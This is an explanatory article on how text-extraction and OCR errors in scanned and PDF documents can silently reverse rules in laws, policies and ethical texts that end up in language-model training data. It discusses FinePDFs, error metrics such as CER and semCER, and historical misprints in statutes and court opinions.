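# How text extraction errors in scanned documents distort laws, policies and ethical texts in AI training data

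## How scanned and PDF documents become training text

Some of the text that language models learn from comes from PDF files and photographs of printed pages. Text extraction converts these files into plain sequences of characters. Most extraction errors do little harm, but they can be more serious in normative text, which includes statutes, policies, codes of ethics and anything else that sets out duties, prohibitions, permissions or standards of right conduct. In such text, a lost "not" or a wrong figure can reverse a rule and still leave a grammatical sentence. Researchers have separately measured several steps between the page and the trained model, but no published experiment appears to follow a single reversed rule through the whole process.

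### Pretraining

Pretraining is the first and largest stage in making a language model. Developers gather a huge body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and after every batch of predictions an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. The procedure does not compare the text with a printed original. If a printed statute reads "may not enter" but the file reads "may enter", training makes the model more likely to predict "enter" straight after "may".

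*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) gives a range of 14 to 36 trillion training tokens for recent models with public documentation. Developing the base model took more than 90% of all the computing for *Olmo 3* (2025), an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Of its 6 trillion pretraining tokens, 805 billion (13.6%) came from academic PDFs transcribed by a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images as input and can therefore write out the text of a page from a picture of it.

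Developers began using PDFs as training text partly because they were running short of web pages. Hugging Face, a company that publishes open models and datasets, reports in its technical post *FinePDFs* (2026) that it had all but exhausted the ordinary web pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and turned to the PDFs in the same archive. The post is dated 6 January 2025, evidently a slip for 2026, since it cites papers from December 2025 and the PDF Association's industry newsletter covered it on 22 January 2026 in *HuggingFace echoes SafeDocs* (2026).

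### What a PDF file contains

The PDF format was originally designed to specify how a document should look on paper, so a PDF is a list of instructions for drawing letters, lines and images at set positions. *olmOCR* (Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues, 2025) shows how one PDF stores a paper's title, with a separate record for each letter that gives its font, size and coordinates. The first letter is at horizontal position 70.9 and the second at 86.5. No record marks a word, paragraph or heading, and the file need not list the letters in reading order. Software has to work out the spaces from the gaps between letters and the reading order from their positions.

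How trustworthy the characters themselves are depends on where the file came from.

A born-digital PDF comes directly from software such as a word processor. It stores characters along with their appearance, so the extracted letters are usually right even when their order is hard to recover. A scanned document contains only images of pages, so extracting its text requires optical character recognition (OCR), which converts images of text into characters.

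Many scans also carry a text layer, the machine-readable characters that a PDF stores. In a scan, this layer is usually the output of an earlier OCR run, saved behind the page image so that people can search the file and copy from it. A reader sees the page image, but a program that extracts the text gets the old OCR output, including any errors. Siebenschuh, Hippe and colleagues (2025) point out in *AdaParse* that extraction tools take all the embedded text indiscriminately, including text that poor recognition software added years earlier.

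*Index Light, Reason Deep* (2026) describes a search system for technical documents. Adding the embedded text of born-digital bridge drawings improved retrieval by 21.3 percentage points, while adding the OCR text of a scanned steel document made it worse by 40.9 points. But one category of pages in that scan had fairly good OCR, and adding the text of those pages raised correct retrievals from 0 of 15 to 13 of 15. This comparison is small, but it suggests that labeling a whole file "good" or "bad" is too coarse.

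### Three routes from file to text

Direct parsing is the fastest method. A program such as PyMuPDF reads the stored characters and guesses the structure from clues like font size and spacing. Hugging Face timed it at 0.0045 seconds a page. Direct parsing extracts nothing from a scan that has no text layer, and it handles columns, tables and formulas badly.

A layout pipeline adds a small machine-learning model that first finds the blocks on the page (paragraphs, tables, captions). The software then matches the stored characters to those blocks, processes each kind of block with specialised tools, and joins the results. Docling, the pipeline Hugging Face chose, took about 2.5 seconds a page, which the team cut to 1.39 by storing the layout model's numbers at lower precision. This method preserves structure better than direct parsing, but it still splits some words and puts some paragraphs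 in the wrong order. As Hugging Face ran it, Docling also takes its characters from the text layer, so any wrong letters there carry over into the output.

The remaining route is to render the page as an image and have a vision-language model (VLM) generate the text token by token, with the stored characters ignored or used only as a hint. Older OCR programs such as Tesseract also start from the image but recognise the text line by line. VLMs give the best reading order and can handle tables and mathematics, but they need expensive graphics processors (GPUs) and sometimes generate plausible text that differs from what is printed. RolmOCR, the VLM used for FinePDFs, reached 5.17 pages a second on one high-end GPU after the team added a check that stops it from repeating itself.

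Costs have fallen enough to make this route practical for very large collections. Poznanski and colleagues put the price of their VLM at $190 per million pages, against $6,240 for the general-purpose GPT-4o at its discounted batch rate. They trained their model on GPT-4o's transcriptions. *LightOnOCR* (2026) uses the same approach for a model of only one billion parameters, trained mainly on transcriptions from a model more than two hundred times its size. Neither model was trained mostly on pages that a person had checked against the original, so either may have learned to repeat the kinds of errors in the transcriptions it was trained on.

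### Counting errors

The standard measure of extraction quality is the character error rate (CER). It is the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or substitute to turn the extracted text into the correct text, divided by the length of the correct text. The word error rate (WER) is the same ratio counted in words.

The sentence "The tenant shall not sublet the flat." has 37 characters, counting spaces and the full stop, and 7 words. If extraction drops "not" and the space after it, four characters are missing, so the CER is 4/37, or 10.8%, and the WER is 1/7, or 14.3%. But nobody scores single sentences, and on a page of 3,000 characters and 500 words the same loss gives a CER of 0.13% and a WER of 0.2%, which most people would call excellent. Four wrong letters in the publisher's address would produce the same CER.

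CER and WER measure how much of a text is wrong. They don't show which words are wrong, which matters more for a rule. Siebenschuh and colleagues give the example of "hyperthyroidism" and "hypothyroidism", which are two edits apart and 86.7% similar by a normalised score, but have opposite treatments. Scores that count matching runs of words have the same problem. In the same paper, a sentence about gravity scrambled into nonsense still scores 0.82 out of 1 on ROUGE, a common score of this type.

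### FinePDFs and the choice of route

FinePDFs is a good running example because its makers published the whole procedure. Hugging Face released the dataset in September 2025 and a revised version in November. It contains about 3 trillion tokens from 475 million documents in 1,733 language-and-script combinations, all from PDFs that Common Crawl found between 2013 and early 2025. English accounts for 207 million of the documents and 1.19 trillion of the tokens.

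After removing corrupt files and exact copies, Hugging Face had 1.29 billion PDFs. Running a vision-language model (VLM) on all of them would have been too expensive, so it followed the approach of *CCpdf* (2023), an earlier and far smaller PDF corpus. Where a document stores its text, that text is read directly, which saves time and avoids new OCR errors. Hugging Face used Docling to read the stored text in 918.5 million files and RolmOCR, a VLM, to transcribe page images from the other 368.8 million.

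A classifier made most of these decisions. The team labelled 1,620 PDFs by hand and trained a model that combines many small decision trees. The model uses 7 features of the whole document and 120 features from eight randomly chosen pages to predict whether the text is extractable or the file needs OCR. On a held-out fifth of the labelled files, it reached an F1 score of 0.71 for the class "needs OCR". F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of files sent to OCR that needed it, and recall, the share of files needing OCR that were sent there.

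If the classifier's precision and recall were equal, its score of 0.71 would mean that 29 of every 100 files that needed OCR, such as scanned statutes, were processed without it. The real figure is probably lower, because the team then set the decision threshold to favour recall as far as its budget allowed. The file counts also suggest a lower figure. Files that Common Crawl had cut short went to OCR automatically, which left about 1.16 billion for the classifier. It sent roughly 21% of those to OCR, although only about 10% of the comparable hand-labelled files had needed it. If the labelled sample is representative, the team accepted a good deal of unnecessary OCR to miss fewer scans. The 0.71 is approximate, because a fifth of the labelled files would contain only some 30 to 45 that needed OCR.

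Some teams don't sort scanned files from born-digital ones first. *POINTS-Seeker* (2026) describes a training set of about 400 billion tokens, made by running a document-transcription model over the Chinese and English files in a public collection of Common Crawl PDFs. This avoids routing errors but exposes every born-digital file to transcription errors.

### A bad text layer on the cheap route

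A hypothetical ministry scanned an old ordinance in 2004, ran the OCR software of the day on it and put the file online. The classifier has to judge whether the text is extractable, and the file does contain characters to extract. If the classifier judges it extractable, Docling's layout model finds the paragraphs on the page, and the parser fills them with characters from the 2004 text layer, without running OCR again. The old OCR errors then enter the training set in well-formed paragraphs, and the document's label lists Docling as the extractor, as it would for a clean born-digital file.

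Hugging Face gives no count of documents that took this path. Its public preview does include a document that went to RolmOCR instead, a May 1975 gazette promulgating an ordinance of South West Africa, in Afrikaans and English. The file was complete, so the classifier must have processed it.

Later systems check for bad text layers as well as missing ones. *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (2026), a study of clinical trial protocols, includes instructions for a software agent to classify each file's text layer as clean, unusable or missing before reading the file. According to the instructions, a broken layer yields "well-formed rows full of wrong characters", and failures happen because the output looks plausible. LiteParse, the extraction engine in *OCRia-nano-1* (2026), checks each page and calls for OCR when it finds a scan or an invisible or garbled text layer.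 These checks should catch gibberish, but a layer with "may now" where the page has "may not" would presumably pass because it isn't obviously garbled.

It is safer to discard the old OCR text and run OCR again on the scanned images, though this requires access to the scans and money to process them. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) describes a Slovene team that did this. The national library supplied scans of books, journals and newspapers, some with separate text files from an older OCR program. The team judged that text to be low quality and full of artifacts, so it ran OCR again with modern tools.

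### How much law and policy arrives this way

Legal and governmental documents make up a substantial part of these collections, although there is no common measure of their share. Hugging Face notes that law is far more prominent in PDFs than in web pages. The top 100 sources of the English part of FinePDFs include the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal publishing site govinfo, state legislatures and the legal site Justia. Sources in other languages include the European Union's law database EUR-Lex and Spain's official gazette.

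Two large collections draw directly on libraries and public bodies. Common Corpus gathers public-domain and openly licensed text. Institutional Books holds nearly a million Harvard Library volumes that Google scanned from 2006 onwards (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025, *Institutional Books 1.0*).

| Collection | Size | Legal, governmental or ethical part | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
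| FinePDFs | about 3 trillion tokens | prominent among top sources; no overall share | Hugging Face |
| Web PDFs sampled for olmOCR | 707 pages, from a crawl of 240 million PDFs | 11% legal | Poznanski and colleagues |
| Common Corpus | about 2 trillion tokens | 407 billion tokens of government, legal and financial text | Langlais and colleagues |
| Institutional Books 1.0 | 242 billion tokens | law 12.9% of volumes; philosophy, psychology and religion 11.6% | Cargnelutti and colleagues |

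The Common Corpus figure includes much text that was never scanned. US patent office documents make up 200.5 billion of the 407 billion tokens, and EUR-Lex another 65 billion. The clearest example of scanned law is the Caselaw Access Project, 13.8 billion tokens of American court decisions that Harvard Law School Library digitised from its printed volumes. The percentages for Institutional Books cover the whole Harvard collection, including volumes still in copyright, and come from a classifier that labelled each volume from its catalogue entry.

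Every word in Institutional Books, a Harvard collection, is OCR output, and 139,212 of its volumes fall under law, second only to language and literature. Google's quality score averages 88.4 out of 100 across the collection, with a standard deviation of 12.3, and scores from a second tool, OCRoscope, average 88.2. Neither score is an error rate. OCRoscope splits a text into short overlapping fragments and counts how many a language detector assigns to the document's language, so a wrong English word in an English statute lowers the score little or not at all.

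Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2026) marked up languages, duplicates and front matter across 217 billion tokens for the "Enriched Text" edition of *Institutional Books*, the newest version of the collection. They ran no new OCR and chose not to correct individual OCR mistakes, so as to stay accountable to the source material. The collection already supplies 97.7% of the training tokens for TypewriterLM, a model of English from before 1913, and part of the data for talkie-1930, a model of English from before 1931. The developers of K2-V2, a present-day reasoning model, used it as a source of long documents in a later stage of training.

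## Which small errors reverse a rule

An extraction error changes a rule, and sometimes reverses it, when it alters an operative word, meaning a word or figure that determines what the rule requires or allows, such as "not", "may", "unless" or "30 days". The most harmful of these errors are also silent, which means the text still reads fluently and the reader gets no hint that anything went wrong. Some of them change only one letter.

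### The parts of a rule

The invented clause "The officer shall not disclose the record unless the court orders it" names who must obey (the officer) and has an operative verb ("shall"), a negation ("not") and an exception ("unless the court orders it"). The exception applies on one condition, that the court gives an order. Many rules also have a threshold, such as a time limit, and a cross-reference to another provision. A longer version of the clause could include both by barring disclosure "for 30 years" and requiring the court's order to come "under section 14".

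| Part | Printed | Extracted | Characters changed | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | The officer | The office | 1 | The duty falls on the institution, and perhaps no longer on the individual |
| Operative verb | shall not disclose | should not disclose | 3 | The ban becomes advice |
| Negation | shall not disclose | shall disclose | 4 | The officer must hand over the record |
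| Condition | unless the court orders it | unless the county orders it | 2 | A local authority can open the record without a judge |
| Exception | the record unless the court orders it | the record | 27 | Even a court order does not permit disclosure |
| Threshold | for 30 years | for 80 years | 1 | Secrecy lasts 50 years longer |
| Cross-reference | under section 14 | under section 11 | 1 | The order must come under a different power |

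These errors probably have different causes. A 3 looks like an 8 in a poor scan, so any OCR program could turn "30 years" into "80 years". "Should" doesn't look much like "shall", so that error is more likely to come from a vision-language model (VLM) that generates plausible text. A whole exception would most likely disappear at a page break or with a dropped line.

The effect of an error also depends on the rest of the sentence. In "The officer shall disclose the record", changing "shall" to "may" turns a duty into a choice. In "The officer shall not disclose the record", the same change gives "may not disclose", which most lawyers would still read as a ban. A program that checked only for changes to words on a list of dangerous words would therefore raise some false alarms. It would also miss errors involving "office" and "county", which no such list includes.

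### The same errors in print

Printers and legislatures have made several of these mistakes without any OCR. In the "Wicked Bible" of 1631, the printers left "not" out of the seventh commandment, which then read "Thou shalt commit adultery". According to Times Higher Education's *Odds and quads* (2013), the publishers faced heavy fines and an order to destroy all 1,000 copies. Readers already knew the commandment, so they could tell the text was wrong.

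A 2007 Arkansas law contained an extra "not", and because the law was new, readers had no familiar version to compare it with. ABA Journal's *In AR, You're Never Too Young to Marry* explains that legislators meant to set 18 as the minimum age for marriage while letting pregnant teenagers marry with parental consent. But the text gave that exception to people under 18 who were "not pregnant", so even toddlers could marry if their parents agreed. The Washington Times (2008) reports that lawmakers noticed the error only after the legislative session had ended. A state commission with the power to correct typos tried to remove the word, but Fox News' *Attempt to Rewrite Law Allowing Toddlers to Marry With Parental Consent Fails* reports that the attempt failed in court. The state repealed the law in April 2008. Text extraction could produce a similar error if a tool ignored the line through a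 struck-out "not".

A threshold has a direction as well as a number, and one wrong word can reverse the direction. The US Class Action Fairness Act of 2005 allowed certain appeals if a party applied "not less than 7 days" after the court's order. Congress intended a seven-day deadline, but this wording set a seven-day waiting period and no deadline. Changing "more" to "less" replaces four characters, the same number removed by deleting "not" and a space.

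Judges recognised this mistake but disagreed about whether they could repair it. In *Bush v. Cheaptickets, Inc*, Bybee (2005) noted that the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had already read the phrase as "not more than". Bybee's court, the Ninth Circuit, left the question open because the appeal had arrived on exactly the seventh day and was on time under either reading. In *Morgan v. Gay*, the Third Circuit called the wording a typographical error and read "less" as "more". The Seventh Circuit refused to do so and relied on a general 30-day limit in the appellate rules, according to FindLaw's *Spivey v. Vertrue, Inc* (2008).

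Some wrong cross-references are easy to spot because the surrounding words contradict them. In the Civil Rights Cases of 1883, Justice Joseph Bradley of the US Supreme Court wrote that certain equal rights rested not on the XIIIth Amendment, "which merely abolishes slavery", but on the XIVth and XVth. In the official reports the sentence ends with "the 13th and 15th Amendments", so it relies on the amendment it has just ruled out. The error was still there when the University of Virginia (2008) described a campaign by one of its law professors, George Rutherglen, to correct it. Legal scholars have always treated it as a typo, and Rutherglen saw little risk of a legal misunderstanding. By contrast, nothing in the officer's clause contradicts "section 11", so a reader would have to look up section 11 to find that it was about something else.

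### Errors that readers repair

Many recognition errors leave a non-word or a stray symbol that readers correct almost without noticing. One scan of the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Witherington v. Witherington*, a case about an underage marriage, contains "their marriage§ are void" and "It was ruled • y this court". Another digitised copy has ".capable in. law" and "too young*", but the original words are clear in all four examples.

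The opinion also depends on the difference between "void" and "voidable". A void marriage never had legal effect, while a voidable one stands until a court annuls it. The court explains that "void" in the state's marriage-age statute means "voidable". In the first scan, a page header splits one use of "voidable" into "void-" and "able". If a cleaning program deleted "able" along with the header, the court would appear to explain why it took "void" to mean "void", and a careful reader would suspect a mistake. But the reader would get no warning if "the marriage is voidable" became "the marriage is void".

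Whether a reader can notice a missing "not" depends partly on the rest of the sentence. If "The officer shall not disclose the record unless the court orders it" loses its "not", it means that a court order for disclosure excuses the officer from disclosing, which makes little sense. A plain ban such as "The officer shall not disclose the record" still makes sense without the "not", so nothing in the sentence reveals the error.

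### What the character error rate counts

The character error rate (CER) doesn't measure how much an error changes a rule's meaning. On a page of 2,000 characters, deleting "not" and the space after it gives a CER of 0.2%, and changing "30 years" to "80 years" gives 0.05%.

A second 2,000-character page with 97.6% accuracy would have 48 wrong characters and a CER of 2.4%, twelve times that of the page without "not". But if all 48 errors resembled "marriage§", a reader could still recover every rule. A team that kept only pages with a CER below 1% would discard this page and keep the one with the reversed rule. Of the seven errors in the table of rule parts, that filter would catch only the lost exception, at 27/2,000 or 1.35%.

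A high error rate still makes rule-reversing errors more likely, though random errors rarely produce silent ones. Suppose each character on the 97.6% page has an independent 2.4% chance of becoming a different lower-case letter. The chance that at least one letter of a "not" changes is 1 − 0.976³, or about 7%. There are 75 ways to replace one letter of "not" with another, and only "now" leaves an ordinary English sentence after "shall", so about one "not" in 1,100 would become "now". Extraction systems don't make errors at random, however, and some produce real words much more often than chance would.

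### Weighting errors by severity

Nguyen and Zang (2026), in *Equal CER, Unequal Damage*, proposed a measure called semCER in October 2026. It keeps the list of edits that CER counts, but replaces the fixed charge of 1 for each edit with a severity between 0 and 1:

semCER = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / m

Here m is the number of characters in the correct text, n is the number of edits, and each s is the severity of one edit. A letter with its accents counts as one character. semCER equals the ordinary CER when every severity is 1, and it can never be higher.

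A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash Preview, assigns the severities. It receives the correct text and the extracted text with one edit marked, and uses a five-level rubric to rate how far that edit prevents a reader from noticing and repairing the error. The examples in the last column are illustrations, not the model's ratings.

| Level | Severity | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Cosmetic change | "The Officer shall not" |
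| 1 | 0.25 | Non-word or obvious error that context repairs | "shall not disc1ose" |
| 2 | 0.5 | Valid word that the reader may notice is wrong | "unless the count orders it" |
| 3 | 0.75 | Visible error, but the original is unrecoverable | "for §0 years" |
| 4 | 1 | False text that reads perfectly | "for 80 years" |

The judge's instructions include a similar example for level 4, in which a team meeting moves from 3pm to 8pm. Both times are possible, and nothing else in the sentence shows which is correct. To get finer scores, Nguyen and Zang average the five severities, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each level. If the judge assigns 75% to level 4 and 25% to level 3, the severity is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.94.

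The judge rated 61 million edits in 16 languages. The edits came from seven transcription systems that Nguyen and Zang ran on 25 public datasets of handwriting, printed documents and photographs containing text. In each of three languages, four or five readers then rated 80 to 87 single edits on the same scale. The rank correlation between the judge's ratings and the readers' ratings was 0.81 in English, 0.66 in Vietnamese and 0.82 in Chinese, where 1 means perfect agreement on the order.

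Those figures are high partly because the sample contained, by design, equal shares of mild, moderate and severe edits. Among edits in the same severity band, the correlations were only 0.30, 0.33 and 0.52. The judge is evidently better at separating harmless errors from serious ones than at ranking errors of similar severity.

Sorting edits by severity is still useful for checking a text. When Nguyen and Zang did this, the top 10% contained 81 to 92% as much reader-rated damage as the 10% of edits that readers rated most damaging. Sorting by how much each edit adds to the character error rate (CER) reached only 29 to 55%.

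Nguyen and Zang found that normalised CER, which ignores capitals, spaces, punctuation and symbols, matched readers' ratings of whole transcriptions at least as closely as semCER did. Its correlations with those ratings were 0.93 in English, 0.90 in Vietnamese and 0.76 in Chinese, compared with 0.89, 0.87 and 0.76 for semCER. Nguyen and Zang therefore recommend normalised CER for the overall score, and semCER for finding the worst errors and for choosing between transcriptions when CER ties or the two scores disagree.

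One test compared readers' judgements with the scores on pairs of transcriptions that plain character error rate (CER) and semCER had ranked in opposite order. English readers agreed with semCER on 71% of the pairs and with normalised CER on 58%. The figures for Chinese were 78% and 60%, while in Vietnamese the two scores did about equally well.

A weighted total doesn't solve the problem for rules, as the two 2,000-character pages show. Even if the judge gives all four deleted characters the maximum severity, the page without "not" has a semCER of 0.2%. If the other page's 48 errors are all at level 1, its semCER is 48 × 0.25 / 2,000, or 0.6%, so the page with the reversed rule still gets the better score. Sorting the errors from both pages by severity would put the missing "not" first.

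The rubric also measures how hard an error is to repair rather than how much it matters, so a wrong digit in a statute's deadline and a wrong digit in the printer's street address could both be level 4. Calculating semCER requires a correct text for comparison, which the developers of a large training set don't have for most of their scans.

The same study has some evidence that errors by general-purpose VLMs are more likely to be silent than errors by older-style OCR systems. It counted how often a wrong letter produced another real word. On printed German the share was 30% for the VLMs and 4% for the two older-style systems, and on printed French it was 30% and 7%. Typical examples from English are "bv" for "by" from an older system and "has" for "had" from a VLM.

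Printed English is an exception to the simple comparison, because 14% of the VLMs' errors there produced real words, against 18% for the older systems. But random letter changes to the same words would have produced real words 5% of the time for the VLMs and 22% for the older systems. So the VLMs still produced real words more often than chance, and the older systems did not.

### The 1928 misprint

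The best-documented case of a silent one-letter error in law began with a printer and involves a 1928 US Supreme Court decision, *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust Co. v. Roberge*, about a home for old people in Seattle. The city's zoning ordinance allowed such a home in a residential district only if the owners of two-thirds of the property within 400 feet consented in writing. The Court struck down this requirement because it gave neighbours a power that belonged to the legislature.

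Justice Pierce Butler wrote in the opinion that a trustee's right to use its land in any legitimate way "is properly within the protection of the Constitution". The first version the Court released had "property" instead of "properly". That one wrong letter gives the full 120-character sentence a character error rate (CER) of 0.8%, and would give a 2,000-character page a CER of 0.05%.

In *A Reign of Error* (2021), University of Florida law professor Michael Allan Wolf points out that a misprint such as "properry" would have been obvious to any close reader. But "property" is a real word that makes sense in the sentence and changes its meaning. The correct version gives constitutional protection to the right to use land. The wrong version makes that right itself a piece of property, so a landowner who could not get permission for a more profitable building could argue that the government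 had taken property and owed compensation.

The Court corrected the word in its official reports in 1929 but did not draw attention to the change. By then, the two main commercial publishers of its opinions had printed the wrong version. The Court began to announce such corrections only in 2015, according to ABA Journal's *Typo in 1928 Supreme Court opinion created 'reign of error'*.

Wolf lists fourteen later reported decisions that contain the error, the first from 1929 and the latest from January 2020. Nine misquoted the 1928 opinion directly, and the other five took the wrong wording from two of those nine. Another fourteen reported decisions quoted the sentence correctly. The wrong word also appears in dozens of lawyers' briefs and in an oral argument before the Supreme Court. In a 2019 case, a federal appeals court printed "property" even though the landowner's brief in that appeal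 used "properly". The landowner's lawyer had used the wrong word in an earlier brief.

The effect on outcomes is less clear. In Illinois in 1929 and Indiana in 2020, the courts decided on other grounds, so the misquotation did no harm. But in 1930 the Supreme Court of Florida used the misquoted sentence to support its finding that a city had acted arbitrarily when it refused a county permission to build a jail. In 2006 a Louisiana court cited the misquotation to show that the owners of a blighted property had a constitutionally protected interest, but ruled against them. In an interview excerpted in History News Network's *A Century-Long "Reign of Error" for SCOTUS Typo*, Wolf said it was impossible to know whether the error had changed any result.

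These readers were judges and lawyers with a professional reason to check the wording, and the correct text was in the official reports from 1929. When Wolf wrote, the error was still on Westlaw, a major legal database, and on the free sites of Cornell's Legal Information Institute, Justia and Wikisource. Google Scholar and Bloomberg Law had the correct word. A training set that drew on several of these sites could easily contain both versions of the sentence.

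## Misread characters in scanned legal collections

OCR software can make one-letter errors like the 1928 misprint at almost every stage. A conventional engine breaks the page image into progressively smaller pieces, matches each piece to a character and checks the resulting words against a dictionary. Smith's *An Overview of the Tesseract OCR Engine* describes these steps for Tesseract, which HP developed between 1984 and 1994 and released as open source in 2005. Later versions of Tesseract use a neural network that recognises a whole line at a time, but older text layers come from conventional engines.

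### From page image to characters

The engine starts from a binary image, in which every pixel is either black or white. Converting a grey or coloured scan to this form can erase faint strokes and turn stains or print showing through from the back of the sheet into black marks. An 8 that loses the left side of its loops looks like a 3. *Using Tesseract*, a practical guide, warns that small defects in sharpness and resolution can affect the result.

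Tesseract then groups connected black areas into blobs and sorts the blobs into lines of text. It sets aside blobs much shorter than a typical letter, which are probably punctuation, accents or dirt, and adds them back once it has found the lines. A decimal point and a speck of dirt can look identical, so "1.5 per cent" could become "15 per cent", or the reverse.

Tesseract divides a line into words by measuring the gaps. Smith shows a printed "11.9%" in which the gap between the first two digits is about as wide as an ordinary space, so treating it as a space would give "1 1.9%". Tesseract marks doubtful gaps as "fuzzy" and resolves them after trying to recognise the words. A mistake at that stage could turn "nowhere" into "now here".

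Part of a word can also disappear before recognition starts. In its documentation for about 25 million scanned book pages, the British Library notes that tight bindings can hide text near the inner margin. If a line ends there with "un-" and the next begins with "lawful", the extracted text may contain only "lawful". The lines above and below would probably lose letters too, which might alert a reader.

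Letters that touch or break cause another set of errors. When Tesseract gets a poor result for a word, it cuts the least certain blob at its narrow points, and if that fails, it tries joining the fragments in different combinations. These errors often change the number of letters. *Statistical Learning for OCR Text Correction* (2016) lists "ri" read as "n", "m" read as "iii" and "which" read as "whicli". It also points out that different engines confuse different characters, so a list of typical errors for one engine may not apply to another.

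The classifier then compares each shape with stored examples of every character. It shortlists candidates, measures each one's distance from the shape, and picks the closest. Old print is difficult because, until about 1800, printers used a "long s" (ſ), which looks like an f without the full crossbar. A classifier with no long s among its examples will often choose "f". This turns "shall" into "fhall", which is obviously wrong, but it also turns "six" into "fix" and "sail" into "fail", which are real words.

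Tesseract also uses the words it has recognised satisfactorily to train a second classifier on that page's typeface, then retries the words it recognised poorly. This helps with unusual type, but if one of the accepted words is wrong, the classifier could repeat the mistake further down the page.

### The dictionary check

A dictionary check repairs many of the non-words that OCR produces, but it turns some of them into the wrong real word.

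For each way of dividing a word into letters, Tesseract collects several candidates, including the best dictionary word, the best number and the classifier's top-ranked word. It multiplies each candidate's total distance from the printed shapes by a constant for its category, then selects the candidate with the lowest result.

Suppose a blot covers the last letter of "not", and the classifier's distances are 10 for "nov", 11 for "now" and 12 for "not". The engine multiplies each distance by 1 for a dictionary word or 1.3 for the classifier's own choice. The scores become 13, 11 and 12, so the engine outputs "now", which has the lowest score. Without the dictionary check, it would have output "nov", which a reader or a spelling program could catch. If the blot had left "not" slightly closer than "now", the same check would have restored the right word. Engines use dictionaries because they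 help far more often than they hurt, but the errors that remain are harder to see.

*Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) shows a similar trade-off when a language model corrects transcriptions of handwritten court rolls. In a few selected lines, the correction reduced the number of errors from ten to four but increased the number of misleading errors from one to three.

A dictionary gives even less protection against misread figures. OCR software may correctly change "3O" (with a letter O) to "30", but a dictionary can't catch "30" misread as "80", because both are valid numbers. Free Government Information, a site about public documents, notes that statistical tables have the same problem because there is no dictionary of known statistics. It also reports a count of OCR errors in 256,416 digitised volumes from the HathiTrust library, using rules that a human expert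 had checked. The rules found at least one error in 84.9% of the volumes but on only 11% of the pages. The page figure is surprisingly low for scanned books, probably because the rules could recognise only some of the errors.

### Confidence scores

Many engines attach a confidence score to each character or word. In Smith's version of Tesseract, a character's confidence is the negative of its distance from the closest stored example, not the probability that the character is right. If a smudge closes the loops of a 3, the shape may closely match an 8, and the engine will then report the wrong digit with high confidence.

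Other engines calculate their scores differently, and outsiders can't always find out how. *OCR and its problems* cautions that ABBYY FineReader, a commercial OCR program, predicts its accuracy using software that nobody outside the company can inspect.

The British Library advises some scepticism about the OCR confidence scores in its book collection, because a correctly read old word may score low if it isn't in a modern dictionary. Mean word confidence rises from 0.50 for pages from the 1510s to 0.76 for pages from the 1890s. The library suggests that people training language models could select pages by OCR quality. In a collection of old statutes, a confidence threshold could discard accurate pages with archaic spelling and keep a high-scoring page with a misread time limit.

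For Common Corpus, Langlais and colleagues trained a separate model, OCRerrcr, to mark individual tokens that are probably wrong. They fine-tuned it on about 1,000 documents with hand-labelled errors, including some government texts. It estimates error rates without a correct copy to compare against, and is more precise than OCRoscope, which scores whole documents. Because it uses the surrounding words, it might flag "fix months", but it would be unlikely to flag a misread "80 years" in a sentence where 80 is plausible.

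### Quality in legal collections

The Caselaw Access Project is the largest collection of scanned American case law, but its notes on data quality include no error rate. The project scanned about 40 million pages from some 40,000 volumes, and a vendor extracted the text with ABBYY FineReader. The collection contains more than 6.7 million cases, according to the Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Caselaw Access Project* page. People checked the party names, docket numbers, citations and dates, but nobody reviewed the text of the opinions. The project accepts general suggestions about OCR but says it cannot process individual corrections.

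Some later copies are cleaner. Free Law Project, the nonprofit behind the case-law site CourtListener, explains in *How does the data in Harvard's Caselaw Access Project compare to CourtListener's* that human editors and machine learning made over a million enhancements to the Harvard data. Most of the work it describes concerns structure and standard fields such as the court's name. Free Law Project occasionally fixes errors in the text, when members of the public report them.

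Lawyers use the Corpus of Founding Era American English (COFEA) to study the US Constitution. It combines statutes, debates, letters and books, mostly from the 18th century. *Meaning Variation and Data Quality in the Corpus of Founding Era American English* (Card, 2025) measures text quality by the share of each document's words that appear in the 1913 edition of Webster's dictionary, supplemented with names, titles and common abbreviations. The documents from HeinOnline, a legal database, are mainly statutes and legislative records, and they had the worst quality over most of the range.

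Card also tried a model of three-character sequences trained on hand-typed 18th-century text. The results were broadly similar, but the model gave some of its worst scores to correctly transcribed notes in the founders' papers, such as a terse entry about brown sugar. It evidently penalises unusual writing as well as bad OCR.

The most useful figures for legal rules are Card's counts of one modal verb in the HeinOnline part:

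| Extracted word | Count |
|---|---|
| shall | 137,392 |
| thall | 29,932 |
| fliall | 12,263 |
| ihall | 11,966 |
| flall | 7,633 |
| flhall | 5,527 |
| lhall | 3,111 |

The six misreadings add up to 70,432 occurrences, or 34% of the table's total. The true share is probably higher, because the table lists only frequent misspellings and leaves out any "shall" that became a real word such as "hall" or "fall". But a reader can correct all six, so they mostly affect keyword searches, and the 34% is little evidence of how often errors reverse a rule.

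Card found some silent errors by a different method, using a language model to generate likely substitutes for words in context. For "fix" in the legal sources, the top substitutes were "three", "four", "two" and "five", which shows that many instances of "fix" were really "six". "Aid" was often a damaged "said". "Fix" and "aid" pass a dictionary test, so the quality score counts them as correct.

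OCR also misread numbers in a newer collection, North Carolina's session laws from 1866 to 1967, which the University of North Carolina's On the Books project processed with Tesseract to find segregation laws. On the Books' *Project Outcomes* reports that OCR got 83.76% of words right and that at least 94% of pages should have no significant errors. If pages hold similar numbers of words, even those "good" pages have more than one word in ten wrong on average, so the standard for a significant error must be fairly lenient. The project found that OCR did poorly on tables and numbers, "especially 3's and 8's". Adjusting the images before OCR improved readability by only 0.1%.

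Newer software can still change a legal reference. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) shows a document parser changing a legal paragraph number on a clean page.

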